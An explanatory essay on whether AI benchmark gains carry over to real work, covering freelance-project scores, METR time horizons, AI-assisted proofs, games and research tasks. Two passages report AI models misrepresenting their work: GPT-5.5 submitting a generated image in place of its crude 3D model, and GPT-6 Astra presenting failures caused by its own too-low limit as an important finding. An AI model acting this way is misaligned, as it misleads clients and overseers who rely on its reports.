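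A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way, and human raters checked some of the ratings. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions that demand no higher level on any other scale. Unlike a score on the capability index, this figure doesn't change when researchers add new models to the comparison.

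ADeLe could make uneven gains easier to interpret. If a new model improves on a mathematics benchmark, the ratings can show whether it now solves problems that demand more reasoning or only those that demand more knowledge. Across 21 models released over several years, the best scores rose in all ten groups of scales, and at a fairly steady rate in most. This suggests a broad gain rather than one confined to a few skills. However, the data include no Claude models, and all the questions are text, which leaves out the visual tasks on which models have been weakest. No question has a rating above 5, which makes the scores of the strongest models less certain.

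Practice can still raise scores when the ratings are fixed. If developers train a model on thousands of level 4 reasoning problems from well-known benchmarks, it will do better on level 4 questions and its ability score will rise. Researchers could check for this by using the ratings to match two sets of questions with the same demands, one from a famous benchmark and one newly written in an unfamiliar format, and comparing old and new models on both. Practice would be the likely explanation if the new models' lead were much larger on the famous benchmark, but if the lead were about the same on both, the gain would be much harder to dismiss as familiarity with the test.

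## Do AI gains carry over to work outside the usual tests?

If AI models had only become better at benchmarks, we would expect them to have improved little at work their developers didn't prepare them for. Psychologists found few clear signs of the Flynn effect outside IQ tests, but there are many signs that AI models have improved outside benchmarks. Agents complete far more paid freelance work than they did in late 2025, and models have proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. But the most striking evidence comes from mathematics and software, and gains in other kinds of work are smaller or harder to measure.

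### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests AI agents on real projects that clients have already paid freelancers to do, such as drawing a floor plan or animating an advertisement. Scale AI, one of the two organizations behind the benchmark, lists 240 projects in 23 fields, for which the freelancers earned $143,991. The freelancers took a median of 11.5 hours per project, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good.

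| Agent | Share of projects completed |
|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 (mid-2026) | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2, and the three before it from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best score rose from six of the 240 projects to the equivalent of about 99 in 13 months. The six projects that Manus completed were worth about $290 each, compared with an average of $600 across all 240.

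This is strong evidence that newer models are better at more than taking tests. A usable floor plan serves a client equally well whether or not the developers trained the model on floor plans.

Part of the rise may come from better working conditions rather than better models. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticizes the work until it approves the work or the money runs out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others, because Fable 5 costs more to run. The Center reports that the critic improves results, but it hasn't published how much of the rise is due to these changes.

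The gain was also smaller than on FrontierMath Tier 4 over a similar period. The success rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, so the best agent still fails at nearly six projects in ten. In log-odds, that is a rise of 3.3, about half the rise on FrontierMath. Part of the difference may be that freelance projects vary more in difficulty than the mathematics problems, which would make the score rise more slowly for the same improvement in capability.

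The scores also depend on who judges the work. The Center built an AI judge and adjusted it to match the human judges on older models, which had completed 3.3% of projects. On newer models, the AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while the human judges passed 6.3% and 8.3%. This resembles a failure of measurement invariance, because a judge that was accurate for older models scored newer ones far too high.

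The Center's explanation is that a judge must open the files in professional software and use it competently, which agents do badly. On one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a picture of its crude 3D model, and a judge had to open the 3D model to notice. The AI judge still ranked the AI models almost correctly, so it could tell which ones were better but not how good they were.

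### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Because these tasks are new, memorized solutions are unlikely to explain this result.

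The doubling time appears to be robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves are less certain. A systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. Such an error would not affect the doubling time, because it would multiply every horizon by the same factor. The doubling time would be wrong, however, if the people METR timed on harder tasks were also more skilled, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

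A steady doubling time for AI time horizons doesn't mean that capability grows steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used item response theory to estimate how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI models. Tasks that take people two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Raising a time horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed this range by early 2025, so the problem affects the earlier part of the trend more than the recent part.

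Outside software, a task's length may be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, agents do no worse on long projects than on short ones. According to the Center for AI Safety, agents still can't do some quick work, such as transcribing music, but they can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. A 27-hour horizon on software tasks therefore doesn't mean that a model can do half of all the work that takes people 27 hours.

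There is also some experimental evidence that newer models make people more productive. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours trying to speed up a program that trains AI models. The researchers randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, but the study covers only one software task.

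### Problems with no known answer

Some of the clearest evidence against memorization comes from mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). Earlier that year, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points (*OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, The Decoder, May 2026). The AI model Fable also helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao judged that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it.

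No training data could have contained these answers, because nobody knew them. Familiarity with a test format can't explain the results either. But they come from mathematics, where a computer can check each step of a proof and developers can easily train models by rewarding correct ones. They also don't provide a success rate, since the public rarely hears about the problems that models try and fail to solve. People contributed to the work too. For example, Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis until the last stages.

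OpenAI has published a different kind of measure, which uses no test questions. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word or part of a word in a text. Its loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. If the model gives the right word a probability of 25%, the loss on that word is 1.39, and at 50% it is 0.69.

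*Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code, which the models had not seen. METR calculated from these figures that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, November 2026).

Practice at answering benchmark questions would do little to lower this loss, so the fall is good evidence that the models themselves have improved. But the fall could partly reflect training on more code of a similar kind, and the text is again software. It is also unclear how much a given fall in loss adds to a model's usefulness.

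### Games and robots

There is some evidence of gains on tasks further from mathematics and code. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report rapid gains on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game. The best models at first had trouble winning it, but half a year later the leading ones won more than 90% of their games at the basic difficulty. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This suggests breadth in a model known mainly for text and code, but one score can't show how fast models are improving at such tasks.

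In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a less encouraging result from another game. In this test, models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game, and the researchers saw little evidence that the models learned from experience. By Chollet's definition of intelligence as learning efficiency, this result matters more than a high score. New models may start with far more skill than their predecessors and still learn little from playing. However, the test is several months old, and newer models may do better.

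### Work that is harder to check

Developers can train a model very effectively when a program can check its answers, because they can reward it for every correct one. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all mainly about programming and mathematics. It found no similar acceleration on a fourth measure, which tests models without external tools. The data for that measure cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration.

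METR has begun to test tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. However, METR rates newer models as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings suggest improvement, but they are too coarse to show how fast models are improving.

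Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but all of their work would have needed revision or been rejected. They did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

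The total failure to reach the employee standard partly reflects how the researchers chose the tasks. They removed one, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. If researchers drop each task once models master it, models will always appear unable to do the remaining work. But newer models still fell short on the remaining tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capability index.

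OpenAI's own experience is also mixed. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's November figures, reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), were more modest. Working without help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference (running a finished model).

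*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that data from OpenAI and Google discredit the usual forecasts. Naam used models' scores on a capability index to predict the length of task they could complete 80% of the time. The predictions were 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious reason not to use an index score to estimate how well a model can do real work. It is weaker evidence against METR's measurements, because Naam compared the companies' data with an extrapolation from the index.

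The 80% threshold also makes a large gap more likely. If 15% of the tasks that employees delegate are impossible or lack necessary information, a model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Employees may also delegate harder work as models improve, so the success rate could stay the same while capability rises. OpenAI reports that its researchers gave agents increasingly complex tasks and that the agents succeeded more often.

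### Can one number describe the gain?

Even a test designed to measure general reasoning may not predict which model people find most useful. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compared models' scores on ARC-AGI, Chollet's test of unfamiliar puzzles, with their ratings on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Models that did better on the puzzles did not consistently get higher ratings.

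Users may vote partly for tone or style, so their preferences are an imperfect measure of usefulness. The finding is also only about how models rank, and two tests can rank models differently even if scores on both rise with every generation.

Dhar and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop looking for an underlying intelligence and instead measure generality, which they define as a model's expected performance across a range of tasks. They compare this to building a robot that plays handball, badminton and polo. Engineers can improve its average performance without assuming it has a general "athletic intelligence". By this definition, AI models can become more general even if no single ability like g has risen.

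The definition avoids the dispute over what g is, but it makes the answer depend on which tasks researchers include. Suppose a new model gains 40 percentage points on tasks that a computer can check and 10 points on all others. The same model's average gain would be 34 points if 80% of the tasks were checkable, but 16 points if only 20% were.

A capability index has the same problem. Benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to grade, as Hong and colleagues point out, so an index built from them gives those tasks extra weight. If models improve fastest at such tasks, the index's yearly rate overstates their progress at other work, by an amount nobody has yet measured.

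The freelance projects and the mathematical proofs make it very unlikely that benchmark gains are mainly artifacts of testing. A rise in general capability is harder to distinguish from many separate improvements, because developers now train models for so many kinds of work. Researchers could at least measure the rate of progress outside benchmarks more accurately by testing older models under the same conditions as newer ones. For example, they could rerun the freelance projects on Opus 4.6 with the current software, budget and critic, then compare its score fairly with those of its successors.
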